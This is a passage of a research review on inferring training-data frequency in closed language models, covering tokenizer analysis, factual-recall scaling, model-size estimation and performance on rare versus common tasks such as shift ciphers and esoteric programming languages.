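| GPT-5 nano | 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 |

The fifth model was gpt-oss-20b. All five models were right every time on only two phrases, and no model was ever right on 11 others. Claude 4, the control, always answered correctly. Phrases that the OpenAI models recognized more often tended to have more search hits on GitHub, with a rank correlation of 0.448.

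### From recognizing a phrase to having trained on it

GPT-5 receives such a phrase as a single token, without access to the separate characters, so to translate it, the model must have learned what that token means. A correct translation is therefore better evidence that GPT-5 was trained on the phrase than it would be for an ordinary phrase. Claude presumably receives the same phrases in smaller, familiar pieces and can translate them without having seen them before.

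The argument fails if GPT-5 also received the phrase as several tokens. A quotation mark or space before a string can change how the tokenizer splits it, and the model could then work out the meaning from the characters. The tester described checking the tokenization of one phrase, but every prompt would need the same check. GPT-5 could also have guessed the translation. The embeddings of these phrases resemble one another more than ordinary embeddings do, so a model that had learned only that a token belongs with advertisements for video sites might produce a translation close enough to be marked correct.

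Even a sound identification is weak evidence of where the phrase came from. GitHub hosts both spam and lists of phrases for moderators to block, so a model could have learned a phrase from such a list without training on any page of the website the phrase advertises. The correlation with search hits does not show that OpenAI used GitHub, because a phrase that is common there is probably common elsewhere on the web.

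A wrong answer is even harder to interpret. GPT-5 recognized more phrases than its two smaller versions, but outsiders do not know whether the three trained on the same text. If they did, the differences come from what each model retained. In the Abkhaz example, the Malayalam word GPT-5 gave means "people", which is close to "population", so the model may have learned roughly what the token meant without being able to reproduce it.

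The long embeddings do not establish whether the phrases appeared in training. If the phrases were absent, weight decay should have shrunk their embeddings along with those of the placeholders. But that assumes OpenAI applied decay to the embeddings and used separate input and output matrices. It is easy to check the released weights for separate matrices, but whether decay was applied depends on the training settings. Several other influences, including reinforcement learning, can also change an embedding's length, and only further training experiments could separate their effects.

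Whatever the cause, embedding length does not seem to rank tokens by frequency in gpt-oss as it does in OLMo. This small-model finding therefore appears not to transfer, although nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that without the company's token counts. A change in training settings can also break the pattern without any change in model size, as happened in the first version of OLMo. The translation test would be more informative if researchers ran it on OLMo, where they could count how many times a token must appear in the training data before the model recognizes it.

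### Estimating the mixture from the order of merges

A published tokenizer can also provide information without any questions to the model. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, use the order of merges to estimate how much of the tokenizer's text was code, how much was French, and so on. Suppose the text is a mixture of English and code, with α the share of code. Made-up counts from two samples of equal length show how the method works:

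| Pair | English sample | Code sample | Expected count in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| t + h | 50 | 10 | 50 − 40α |
| semicolon + line break | 0 | 60 | 60α |
| o + u | 25 | 10 | 25 − 15α |

If the tokenizer merged the pairs in this order, then

50 − 40α ≥ 60α ≥ 25 − 15α

The first inequality gives α ≤ 1/2 and the second gives α ≥ 1/3, so between a third and a half of the text was code. More merges narrow the range. Hayase and colleagues use up to 30,000, recount the pairs after each one, and look for the mixture that comes closest to satisfying all the inequalities.

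They tested the method on tokenizers they had trained themselves. For mixtures of ten languages, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points when the samples came from the same source as the tokenizer's text, and about 1.7 points when they used Wikipedia to analyse tokenizers built from general web pages. Outsiders studying a commercial tokenizer are closer to the second case, but an estimate with that much error is still useful.

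The text used to train GPT-2's tokenizer was an estimated 99% English. For GPT-3.5's tokenizer, an estimated 63% of the training text was code, and for GPT-4o's, an estimated 39% was in languages other than English. The tokenizer that Anthropic used for Claude 1 and 2 was trained on text that was an estimated 57.5% code and only 3.7% non-English.

These figures describe the text used to train the tokenizer, which can differ greatly from the text used to train the model. Meta reported that the first Llama model's training data was 82% web pages and 4.5% books. Hayase and colleagues estimate that its tokenizer's training data was 11.3% English web pages and 23.1% books, and they suspect that Meta used a different mixture for the tokenizer. Their method may also overestimate books, since it found at least 7% in every tokenizer's data, including that of GPT-2, whose developers did not set out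 to include any. But an overestimate of books is unlikely to explain the whole difference in web pages.

Llama 3 is an even clearer case, because Meta copied about 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's tokenizer and added 27,744 of its own. Most of Llama 3's vocabulary therefore reflects text that OpenAI collected. The added merges suggest text that was 48.5% non-English, but Meta reported that just over 5% of the model's own training data was non-English. Meta apparently chose the additions to improve coverage of other languages rather than to match the model's corpus.

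### Tracing individual websites

Tokenizers can also contain traces of particular sources. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), Tong, Du and colleagues built tokenizers from a random half of 4,133 websites taken from C4, a public collection of web pages. To test whether a site was in that half, they trained 96 more tokenizers on random selections of sites, some with that site and some without, and compared the unusual tokens in these with those in the tokenizer being tested.

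The measure of success was the probability that a method scores a site from the tokenizer's training text higher than one from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. For a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the best method scored 0.771 overall and 0.882 on the largest sites, which had 800 to 1,200 pages each. Comparing merge order scored 0.495, about the same as guessing, although merge order works well for estimating the makeup of a whole training mixture.

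Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, explain why with a simple model. A string becomes a token if

*b* + *f* ≥ θ

where *f* is its count on the site, *b* is its count in the rest of the text, and θ is the count needed for a place in the vocabulary. Say θ is 1,000. A string with 900 occurrences elsewhere and 200 on the site gets a token only if the site was included. A string with 50,000 occurrences elsewhere gets one either way. Rare tokens therefore carry most of the evidence about a site, while one site is usually too small to change the order in which common strings merge.

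Jain and colleagues scored each site by how much of its text falls on rare tokens, then compared that with what they would expect if the tokenizer had never seen the site. On the same websites and vocabulary size, this raised the score from 0.771 to 0.875, using at most 20 extra tokenizers.

Both studies used a small text collection for such a large vocabulary. When Jain and colleagues removed every token with fewer than 256 occurrences, they lost about 115,000 of 200,000 tokens. A developer with far more text would have a higher θ, so a single site would be less likely to push a string over it. Still, a single source can sometimes be enough. Land and Bartolo searched the public text behind the tokenizer of StarCoder2, an open model for code, and traced several long tokens to one document that repeated the same filler text, and some Swiss German words to a single file of solutions to a word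 game.

Tong and colleagues assume that a site in the tokenizer's text is also in the model's training data, and they give Llama as an example where the two match. The estimates by Hayase and colleagues are a reason to doubt that. A developer could also have filtered a site out of the training data after building the tokenizer.

### Why near-zero counts cannot locate a threshold

Under-trained tokens give outsiders a set of strings that probably had counts close to zero in a closed model's training data, information they otherwise lack. These strings cannot help locate a frequency threshold, because a fact that never appears in training should have no reliable linear map whether the threshold is 40 co-occurrences or 4,000. Common names do not help either, because "Paris" would be in the vocabulary whether it appeared a million times or a billion.

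These traces may be more useful for choosing a proxy corpus. The gambling phrases were common enough in the text used to build GPT-4o's tokenizer to get their own tokens, yet GPT-5 often fails to interpret them correctly. OpenAI may have filtered out most such pages before training GPT-5, in which case a proxy corpus for it should leave them out too. Copying the tokenizer's overall data mixture would be riskier. For Llama 3, treating the 48.5% estimate as the non-English share of the model's training data would overstate that share almost tenfold, and would probably lead to overestimating how often facts that people write about mainly in other languages appeared in that data.

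## Factual recall as a measure of training frequency

Under-trained tokens reveal only which strings almost never appeared in a closed model's training data. Factual questions can cover the whole range of frequency, from the capital of France to the founding year of an obscure museum, and outsiders need only the text of the model's answers. If models recall rare facts less well than common ones, outsiders can ask a closed model about facts whose frequency in public text they know and measure how steeply its accuracy falls as the facts become rarer.

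### Counting the documents behind trivia questions

The approach came from work on models whose training data is public. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took questions from two datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and counted the training documents relevant to each one. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence.

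Kandpal and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo and BLOOM families of open-data models, the largest of which has 176 billion parameters. That model, from the BLOOM family, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when about 10 training documents mentioned both the entity in the question and the answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. Frequency therefore affects factual recall in a model 25 times the size of OLMo-7B, the largest model in which Merullo and colleagues measured the effect of frequency on linear maps.

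Questions about rare facts don't seem to be inherently harder, since people who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any of the relevant documents for a sample of questions, which meant deleting about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell most on questions that originally had many relevant documents. This is good evidence that the documents matter, but the experiment compared having all of them with having none, rather than having 100 with having 1,000.

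The counts are noisy. In a hand-checked sample of 300 documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

### The quintillion-parameter forecast

On questions from the Natural Questions dataset with fewer than 100 relevant training documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.98). Extending this trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a BLOOM model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters, about six million times as many as the largest one, to match people or a strong question-answering system. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 10¹⁵, a thousand times lower.

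Recent results suggest that this was too pessimistic for at least some rarely documented facts. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,094 questions using web documents that a standard quality filter would discard. They chose facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. Without search tools, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 each failed on less than 3% of the questions, either by giving no accepted answer or by including a wrong one. Kimi K3 was the best of the 32 models at giving both accounts, but did so for only 52.4% of questions.

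This test differs from the older one. Pan and colleagues kept a question only if authoritative sources such as Wikipedia also supported each answer, so many of the facts are probably better documented than the discarded pages suggest. The old forecast also assumed that only the model would grow, but training corpora have since grown from hundreds of billions of tokens to 15 trillion or more.

However, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) write in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that failures on rare facts persist even though scaling has improved average performance.

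### References on 24 topics

Smith and colleagues predict from superposition that both model size and a topic's frequency in the training data improve recall. To test this, they asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The training corpora were undisclosed, so they used the number of works on each topic in OpenAlex, a public index of scholarship, as a proxy for frequency. The counts ranged from 32 for school dropout prevention in rural areas to 8.6 million for energy.

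The models produced 8,913 references. SourceVerify, an automated service, compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with real records, and any contradicted detail counted against the model. A language model then judged whether the work was relevant to the topic. The quality score, from 0 to 1, is the product of the two results.

Matthew Smith, the first author, co-founded SourceVerify, so his four co-authors ran the comparison with human raters. The raters agreed with the service in 94.4% of cases. In every disagreement, the service had failed to confirm a real work, so it probably did not raise any model's score by accepting invented references.

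The researchers fitted this curve to 16 dense models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

*P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of works on the topic, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Across the 16 models, R² was 0.60. Size alone accounted for 42% of the variation, and *S* accounted for another 18%. Separate fits within the four model families had R² between 0.74 and 0.94, but each used only three to six models.

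DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, was not among the 16 models used to fit the curve, so it can serve as a rough check on it. For climate change, with 1.2 million works, the curve gives 0.91 and the model scored 0.90. For rural dropout prevention, the curve gives 0.56 and the model scored 0.43. Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 on the rural topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, while the published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures come from extending the curve far beyond any model in the fit, but they are a tiny fraction of a quintillion.

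The smallest models seemed to fill in a template more than recall specific works. Eight of the nine political science references from the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Larger models recalled more obscure works. The median work that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

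### Trading model size against topic coverage

The sigmoid is almost straight near its middle. In three of the four families, quality rose by about 0.22 for every tenfold increase in parameters. Across families, it rose by about 0.08 for every tenfold increase in the number of works on a topic.

Suppose a model scores 0.40 on some topic. A model ten times as large would score about 0.62. For the smaller model to score 0.62, it would need a topic with more works, by

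0.22 / 0.08 = 2.75 tenfold steps

which is 10^2.75, or roughly 600 times as many works.

But the two slopes come from different fits, one within families and one across them. The joint formula gives 1.48 / 0.46 ≈ 3.2 tenfold steps, or about 1,650 times as many works. Moving each coefficient by one standard error puts that multiple anywhere from about 600 to 5,500, and Smith and colleagues warn that their standard errors are probably too small.

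A topic with 600 times as many works also does not necessarily have 600 times as many mentions of each work, because most new papers add facts rather than repeat old ones. If mentions of a typical work grew with the square root of the number of works on the topic, for example, they would increase only about 24-fold. The comparison shows that model size greatly affects recall, but it cannot be used to calculate how many training examples an increase in parameters is equivalent to.

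### What the closed models showed

The study included seven closed models. Their average quality ranged from 0.43 for GPT-5 nano to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5 at 0.76. Recall rose with the topic count in 37 of the 38 models, with a median rank correlation of 0.55.

The exception was a closed model, Grok 3, with a correlation of −0.04. DeepSeek V4 Pro's correlation was also close to zero, at 0.02. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the model being right so often that frequency could make little difference. That explanation is less convincing for Grok 3, whose average of 0.69 was below GPT-5's.

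Nobody outside the companies knows how large these models are, but size is the same for every question put to a single model. The formula can therefore be rearranged as

ln [*q* / (1 − *q*)] = β log₁₀ *S* + *k*

where *q* is quality and the constant *k* absorbs the model's size along with anything else that affects all topics equally. Outsiders can estimate β, the response to frequency, without knowing the size. They should use this form rather than compare raw scores, because the same β has less visible effect near the top of the curve. With β at 0.46, ten times as many works add about 0.12 when quality is 0.5, but only about 0.04 when it is 0.9. A frontier model could appear less sensitive to frequency just because it knows more.

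### Estimating a model's size from obscure facts

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) worked backward from factual recall to estimate how many parameters closed models have. Bojie Li, the paper's sole author, is chief scientist of Pine AI, an AI assistant company. He published the paper in April and revised it in July.

The test has 1,400 questions, in seven tiers of obscurity, about facts that a model has to store because it cannot work them out, such as the founding years of institutions and the research fields of computer scientists. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rises by 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and the fitted line has an R² of 0.91. When this line is used to estimate a closed model's size, the 90% prediction interval is about threefold in either direction.

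The good fit did not make the estimates stable. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reran the April version and found two problems. The code had raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said otherwise, and at least 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Estimates for GPT-5.5 changed as follows:

| Version | Treatment of wrong answers | Estimated parameters | 90% interval |
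|---|---|---|---|
| Li, April | Penalty, with tier scores raised to at least zero | 9.7 trillion | 3.2 to 29 trillion |
| Sturb and LawrenceC | Penalty, with negative tier scores allowed | 1.5 trillion | 0.3 to 8.3 trillion |
| Li, July | No penalty | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |

In his reply to the rerun, Li accepted that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. Recall was still linked to the logarithm of model size in the rerun.

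Refusals make the problem worse. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions in the fifth tier and scored 51.1% overall, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% and scored 72.6%. On the fitted line, the gap in scores would make Sonnet 4 look about 22 times smaller, although it may know just as much. Reasoning before answering can also change a model's score without changing its weights, and it raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 17.3 percentage points. A refusal or wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the fact was rare in the model's training data.

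Both studies suggest counting all the parameters in a mixture-of-experts model, rather than only those active for each token. In Li's data, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in recall among these models and active parameters for 41%. Smith and colleagues found that these models roughly followed the trend for dense ones when plotted by total size. However, Sturb and LawrenceC point out that the active counts cover a narrow range, which exaggerates the difference. In the April version, the typical error in estimating size was 1.49-fold with total parameters and 1.69-fold with active ones.

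### Explaining recall by size without circularity

Using an estimate like Li's to place GPT-5.5 on Smith and colleagues' curve would be circular, because it infers size from recall. If a developer had trained a modestly sized model on an unusually large number of obscure facts, the model's good recall would inflate the size estimate, and the result would then seem to confirm that large models recall more.

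OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose size is public, shows how wrong an estimate of model size from recall scores can be. It scored 0.14 on references, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32, so someone who knew only the scores would have guessed that the OpenAI model was smaller. The difference could come from training data, architecture or post-training, and recall scores alone are not enough to separate these causes.

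Li's tiers also cannot show the effect of frequency. He assigned questions to tiers by which of six reference models could answer them. For example, a question belongs in the third tier if Qwen3 32B answers it and Qwen2.5 7B does not. Larger models therefore do better on the harder tiers partly because of how the tiers were defined. Testing the effect of frequency requires frequency counts that do not depend on any model's answers.

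### How well public counts stand in for private ones

The best direct evidence that one corpus can stand in for another comes from Kandpal and colleagues, who counted the documents relevant to the same TriviaQA questions in five public collections. Rank correlations between the collections' counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. The correlation between the Pile and ROOTS, BLOOM's training corpus, was 0.97, and the lowest correlations all involved Wikipedia. If a frontier developer's corpus resembles these collections, a public one should give a good overall ranking of facts by how often they appear in the developer's corpus.

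This agreement has limits. The counts run from a few documents to more than 100,000, so two collections can match on which questions are common and which are rare but differ in the order of the rare ones. The comparison also excluded questions with no relevant documents and used collections from before developers added trillions of tokens of synthetic text.

Repetition can also change the ranking. Suppose 10 Wikipedia pages and 10 other pages support one fact, while 30 pages outside Wikipedia support another. A developer who trains on Wikipedia four times gives the first fact 50 exposures and the second 30, reversing their order. Pan and colleagues chose low-quality web pages partly to avoid this, since developers are less likely to repeat them. In their tests, models gave both accounts of a disputed fact more often when more pages supported the less common account. But developers might filter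 out low-quality pages. The counts would then reflect other text that happens to agree with those pages.

Measures of fame indicate training frequency less directly than document counts do. For 345 computer scientists, Li found that citations and h-index together accounted for only about 35% of the variation in how often models recognized them. Some of the citation counts belonged to other people with the same name. For 78 institutions, places and other entities, English Wikipedia page views accounted for about 60%. These figures reflect both errors in the proxy and everything else that affects recall, so they do not measure how closely page views match frequency in the training data.

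An entity's fame is also a poor guide to how often text states a particular fact about it. Text about a famous bridge repeats its name often but rarely mentions when it opened. Among the most prominent entities in the test, models got names right 73% of the time but founding or opening years only 47%. Among the most obscure, the figures were 30% and 26%.

Another problem with the OpenAlex counts is that the task is harder for topics with fewer works. A model asked for ten references on energy can cite famous works from among millions. Only 32 works match rural dropout prevention, so the model must recall nearly a third of them or cite less relevant works. Some of the apparent effect of frequency could therefore come from having fewer acceptable answers.

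### Larger models with longer corpora

Developers often train their larger or newer models on more text, so better recall may come from the model's size or from the extra text. Comparing BLOOM models of different sizes separates these two effects better than most comparisons do, because they were all trained on the same collection of text. Recall still improved with size.

Li's data provide a less direct check. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Sturb and LawrenceC also found no meaningful trend in the April data. If larger corpora had been enough to raise obscure facts above a fixed number of occurrences, newer models should have recalled more of them than older models of the same size.

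This is some evidence that recall was limited mainly by the models' capacity to store facts, rather than by their exposure to them. But release date is a crude measure of corpus length. The extra text may have been mostly code, worked solutions and synthetic documents that rarely mention an obscure museum. Newer models may also refuse to answer more often.

### Recall and the four meanings of transfer

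These results best support the claim that the direction of the effect transfers. Common facts are easier to recall in open models of up to 176 billion parameters with known corpora, and six of the seven closed models that Smith and colleagues tested showed the same pattern when frequency was estimated from a public proxy. Support for a common formula is weaker, because the sigmoid fits dense open-weight models fairly well, but researchers cannot refit its size term on closed models without knowing their sizes. Neither study shows whether the same number of co-occurrences is enough in every model, because counting works on a topic is different from counting sentences that pair two names. Researchers can ask any model the same questions, but this measures its answers and cannot replace fitting a linear map.

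OLMo-7B could answer questions about constellations correctly without a good linear map, so recall alone doesn't show how a model represents a fact. Recall of scholarly references is even harder to interpret, because the same citation appears almost word for word in many bibliographies. GPT-5 could reproduce a citation as a memorized string without any general map from papers to their authors.

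## Sensitivity to common and rare tasks and wordings

Questions about facts test what a model has stored. Researchers can also give a model tasks whose instructions contain everything it needs, and vary only how familiar the task or its wording is. For example, decoding a message by moving each letter back two places is no harder than moving each letter back thirteen, but the thirteen-place version is far more common online. If a closed model does much better on the thirteen-place version, it can't be because the model lacked information it needed for the two-place version.

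### Three predictions about a text predictor

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) made three predictions from the fact that pretraining teaches models to predict Internet text. A model should do better on tasks that appear often in text, because it has had more examples to learn from. It should also do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text and when the input is likely, though the effect of the input was expected to be weaker.

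The second prediction is the least obvious, since a coded message has only one correct decoding, however odd it sounds. By Bayes' rule,

*P*(answer | input) ∝ *P*(input | answer) × *P*(answer)

If a model knew the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer and the second would make no difference. But suppose the model's knowledge is imperfect, and the first factor is only 100 times as large for the correct decoding as for a near miss. If the second factor is 1,000 times as large for the near miss, because it is likelier English, the product is 10 times as large for the near miss.

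McCoy and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to decode shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Shifts of 1 and 3 are common in explanations of ciphers, and 3 is the shift Julius Caesar used. GPT-4 correctly decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. In one failure, "Well, if they don't come, so be it" became "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it".

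GPT-4 was also less accurate when the answer was unlikely text. When it decoded a cipher with a shift of 13, its accuracy fell from 51% on ordinary news sentences to 13% on scrambled strings of unlikely words. When it encoded the sentences instead, making the unlikely text the input, accuracy fell from 21% to 11%.

| Task | Common version | Rare version | GPT-4, common | GPT-4, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
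| Decode a cipher | Shift of 13 | Shift of 2 | 51% | 2% |
| Encode into Pig Latin | Add "-ay" | Add "-uv" | 39% | 13% |
| Form an acronym | First letters | Second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Apply a formula | 9/5 *x* + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 7/5 *x* + 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | Reverse order | 80% | 32% |
| Sort numbers (control) | Ascending order | Descending order, about equally common | 82% | 80% |

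The control in the last row helps rule out a general difficulty with reversing an order. In the C4 web pages, alphabetical order is about 150 times as common as reverse alphabetical order, while ascending and descending order are about equally common. GPT-4's accuracy differed greatly only between the two alphabetical orders.

Pig Latin allowed a finer comparison because its variants differ only in the syllable they add to words that begin with a vowel. Across four variants, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 23% to 42% as the number of mentions in the Pile rose from 8 to 68.

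A shift of 13 is by far the most common shift cipher in C4, a public corpus, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of forum posts and explanatory articles than C4. A proxy corpus can therefore distinguish common tasks from rare ones but still rank the common ones in the wrong order.

### Near-equal accuracy and longer reasoning in o1

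OpenAI trained o1, released in preview in September 2024, to reason step by step before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1 on the same pairs of tasks and found that it did about as well on the rare versions as on the common ones. For example, it scored 100% on acronyms formed from first letters, the common version, and 99.9% on those formed from second letters.

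Scores that high leave no room for a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Its accuracy on ciphers with shifts of 13 and 12 was about the same when the hidden sentence was likely, but differed for less likely sentences. The likelihood of the answer itself still had a large effect, with accuracy on the cipher task ranging from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

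OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users but reported its length in tokens. For ciphers and acronyms, o1 used far more tokens on the rare version of the task than on the common one, although its accuracy was almost the same on both. For the other three tasks, the two versions took similar numbers of tokens.

### Reasoning models of 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have tested the frontier reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 on these matched pairs, so the size of the effect in those models is unknown. Related experiments suggest that it is small on easy ciphers but may still be large in programming.

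Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, tested models on all 25 possible shifts, with 25 words for each. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged between 93.6% and 98.4%, depending on how much it reasoned. GPT-4o averaged 79.5% and Llama 3.1 405B averaged 44.2%. These averages limit how large a frequency effect could be. Even if o3-mini at its best decoded every word with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, it must have averaged

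(25 × 98.4 − 3 × 100) / 22 ≈ 98.2%

on the other 22 shifts, a gap of less than two points. The same calculation for Llama allows a gap of about 63 points.

The test was easy, however, because each message was a single seven-letter word likely to appear in ordinary text. If errors are independent and equally likely on every letter, 98.2% accuracy on seven letters corresponds to about 88% on a sentence of 50 letters. A two-point gap on words could therefore become a 12-point gap on sentences. Asking for a strategy in a different way also cut o3-mini's score at its highest reasoning setting to 24.6%. The researchers attribute such drops to answers in the wrong format.

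Reasoning can also lead a model to consider how likely an answer is when that should be irrelevant to the task. In an informal trial with a Caesar cipher, *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 decoded a message correctly, but its reasoning contained repeated doubts about the result because it "does not make sense in English". The model failed to encode a message, even though its intermediate steps were correct.

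The gap is much wider in programming. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models on the same 80 problems in familiar and obscure programming languages. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than about 11% in any of the five obscure languages. GitHub has about 685,000 repositories tagged as Python, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare, two of the obscure languages.

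Rarity only partly explains the low scores, because the inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose, as Sharma and Chopra acknowledge. Repository counts also predict the scores poorly among the five languages. The best score was 11.2% in Befunge-98, which has 86 repositories, and 6.2% in Brainfuck, which has over 20 times as many. No model solved anything in Whitespace, although it has more repositories than Befunge-98.

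Most of the gap disappeared when models had tools. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let models edit files and run their programs before submitting them. GPT-5.4 then averaged 99.7% across four of the languages, often by writing a Python program that generated code in the obscure language. When the researchers banned this method, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64. A high score in a rare language may therefore depend on skill in a common one. But Brainfuck has only eight commands, so even simple programs become very long, and an expert human might well use another language to generate them too.

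### Grammar with rare words

Researchers can also keep a task the same and change its vocabulary. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) does this with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other contains an error. For each of BLiMP's 67 types of contrast, White and Arase generated 1,000 new pairs at each of three levels of word frequency. The common words appear roughly 3,000 to 300,000 times per billion words of English, the middle group 250 to 1,600 times, and the rarest 16 to 160 times.

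The study varied only the nouns, verbs and adjectives. Each replacement had to fit the grammatical pattern, which meant checking, for example, whether a noun named a living thing or a verb could take an object. The word frequencies came from a public list, so they are estimates for every model tested.

The models were open-weight versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 4 and Mistral with up to 72 billion parameters. A model was correct if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. In the seven base models, which had no instruction tuning, accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points from the most common words to the rarest. The drop did not vary consistently with size, since the larger model lost more accuracy in the Gemma and Qwen families and less in the Llama family.

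The average change is small, but some individual changes are larger, in both directions. When White and Arase asked six of the base models directly whether each sentence was acceptable, accuracy fell by 15.1 points on one set of passive sentences. To reject one of them, "Splicers weren't flounced", a model has to know that "flounce" does not normally take an object. Accuracy fell by 17.9 points on a set of sentences with "himself" and "herself", where the model may need to know that a bhikkhuni (a Buddhist nun) is a woman.

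Subject-verb agreement mostly held up with rare words. It improved by 5 points in sentences where another noun comes between the subject and verb, as in "This gamine who had homogenized most zombis has whopped some galangals". With common words, a familiar sequence such as "sergeants have" can lead a model to the wrong verb form, and rare words remove that cue. The models seem to apply a visible grammatical rule to words they have rarely seen, but to have trouble with facts about particular words. That trouble resembles the difficulty with rare facts, even though the task looks like a test of grammar.

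Some of the decline came from the sentences themselves. On the constructions where accuracy had declined, three native English speakers chose the right sentence in 97.7% of their decisions with common words and 87.7% with the rarest. They also said more often that they could not decide when the words were rarest. The models' accuracy on these items fell by 6.7 points, or by 4.2 points when White and Arase kept only the items that at least two of the speakers had judged as intended.

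*WUGNECTIVES* (2025) found no significant link between how common a connective such as "because" is and how well models drew inferences from it. Connectives are generally common, so the result could mean that extra examples stop helping once a word is common enough.

### Matching a corpus to a benchmark

If familiar wording helps, a model should score higher on a benchmark whose words are common in its training text. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured the match with

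cross-entropy = −Σ *Q*(*w*) log₂ *P*(*w*)

where *Q*(*w*) is word *w*'s share of the benchmark and *P*(*w*) its share of the corpus. A lower value is a closer match. A drop of one bit means that the benchmark's words are, on a geometric average, twice as common in the corpus.

The researchers trained models with 0.4 to 3.4 billion parameters from scratch on four public corpora. For the largest models, the measure correctly predicted how three of the corpora would rank on all eight benchmarks shown in the main comparison. They then filtered two of the corpora, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, keeping 20% to 100% of each one's documents, and trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of the remaining text. For DCLM, accuracy on the seven target tests rose by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit drop in cross-entropy (correlation −0.997).

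That correlation describes average scores at five levels of filtering of a single corpus, in models with the same size and training recipe, so it does not mean that word frequencies explain nearly all benchmark performance. Accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend. The filter also removes whole documents, so it changes topics along with vocabulary, and text that shares words with a science quiz is probably about science.

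These comparisons covered only disclosed corpora, because the calculation needs the corpus's word frequencies. Outsiders could substitute frequencies from a proxy corpus, but closed models also differ in size, training recipe and post-training, which Kim and colleagues kept the same. Their tests counted the answer with the highest probability as the model's choice, and a closed model's interface may not return those probabilities.

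### Rival explanations for a frequency effect

Better scores on a common task could have several causes other than its frequency in pretraining, including tokenization. GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words that its tokenizer treats as single tokens, so it could identify the letters in ordinary words. But the tokenizer may split a coded word such as "Ygnn" into more pieces with one shift than with another. To control for this, researchers could put a space between all the letters or use the published tokenizer to choose messages of equal length in tokens. White and Arase matched sentence pairs by token count and still found an average loss of 2.4 points with the rarest words, so longer token sequences do not explain their result.

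The rare task may also be harder. Finding the second letter of a word takes more work than finding the first, which could account for o1's longer reasoning on the rare acronyms. The cipher with a shift of 2 is a better test, because it takes less counting than a shift of 13 and GPT-4 still did worse on it. Researchers could also train a small model on an equal number of examples of each version. If the model still did worse on the version that is rare in ordinary text, difficulty would explain at least part of the gap.

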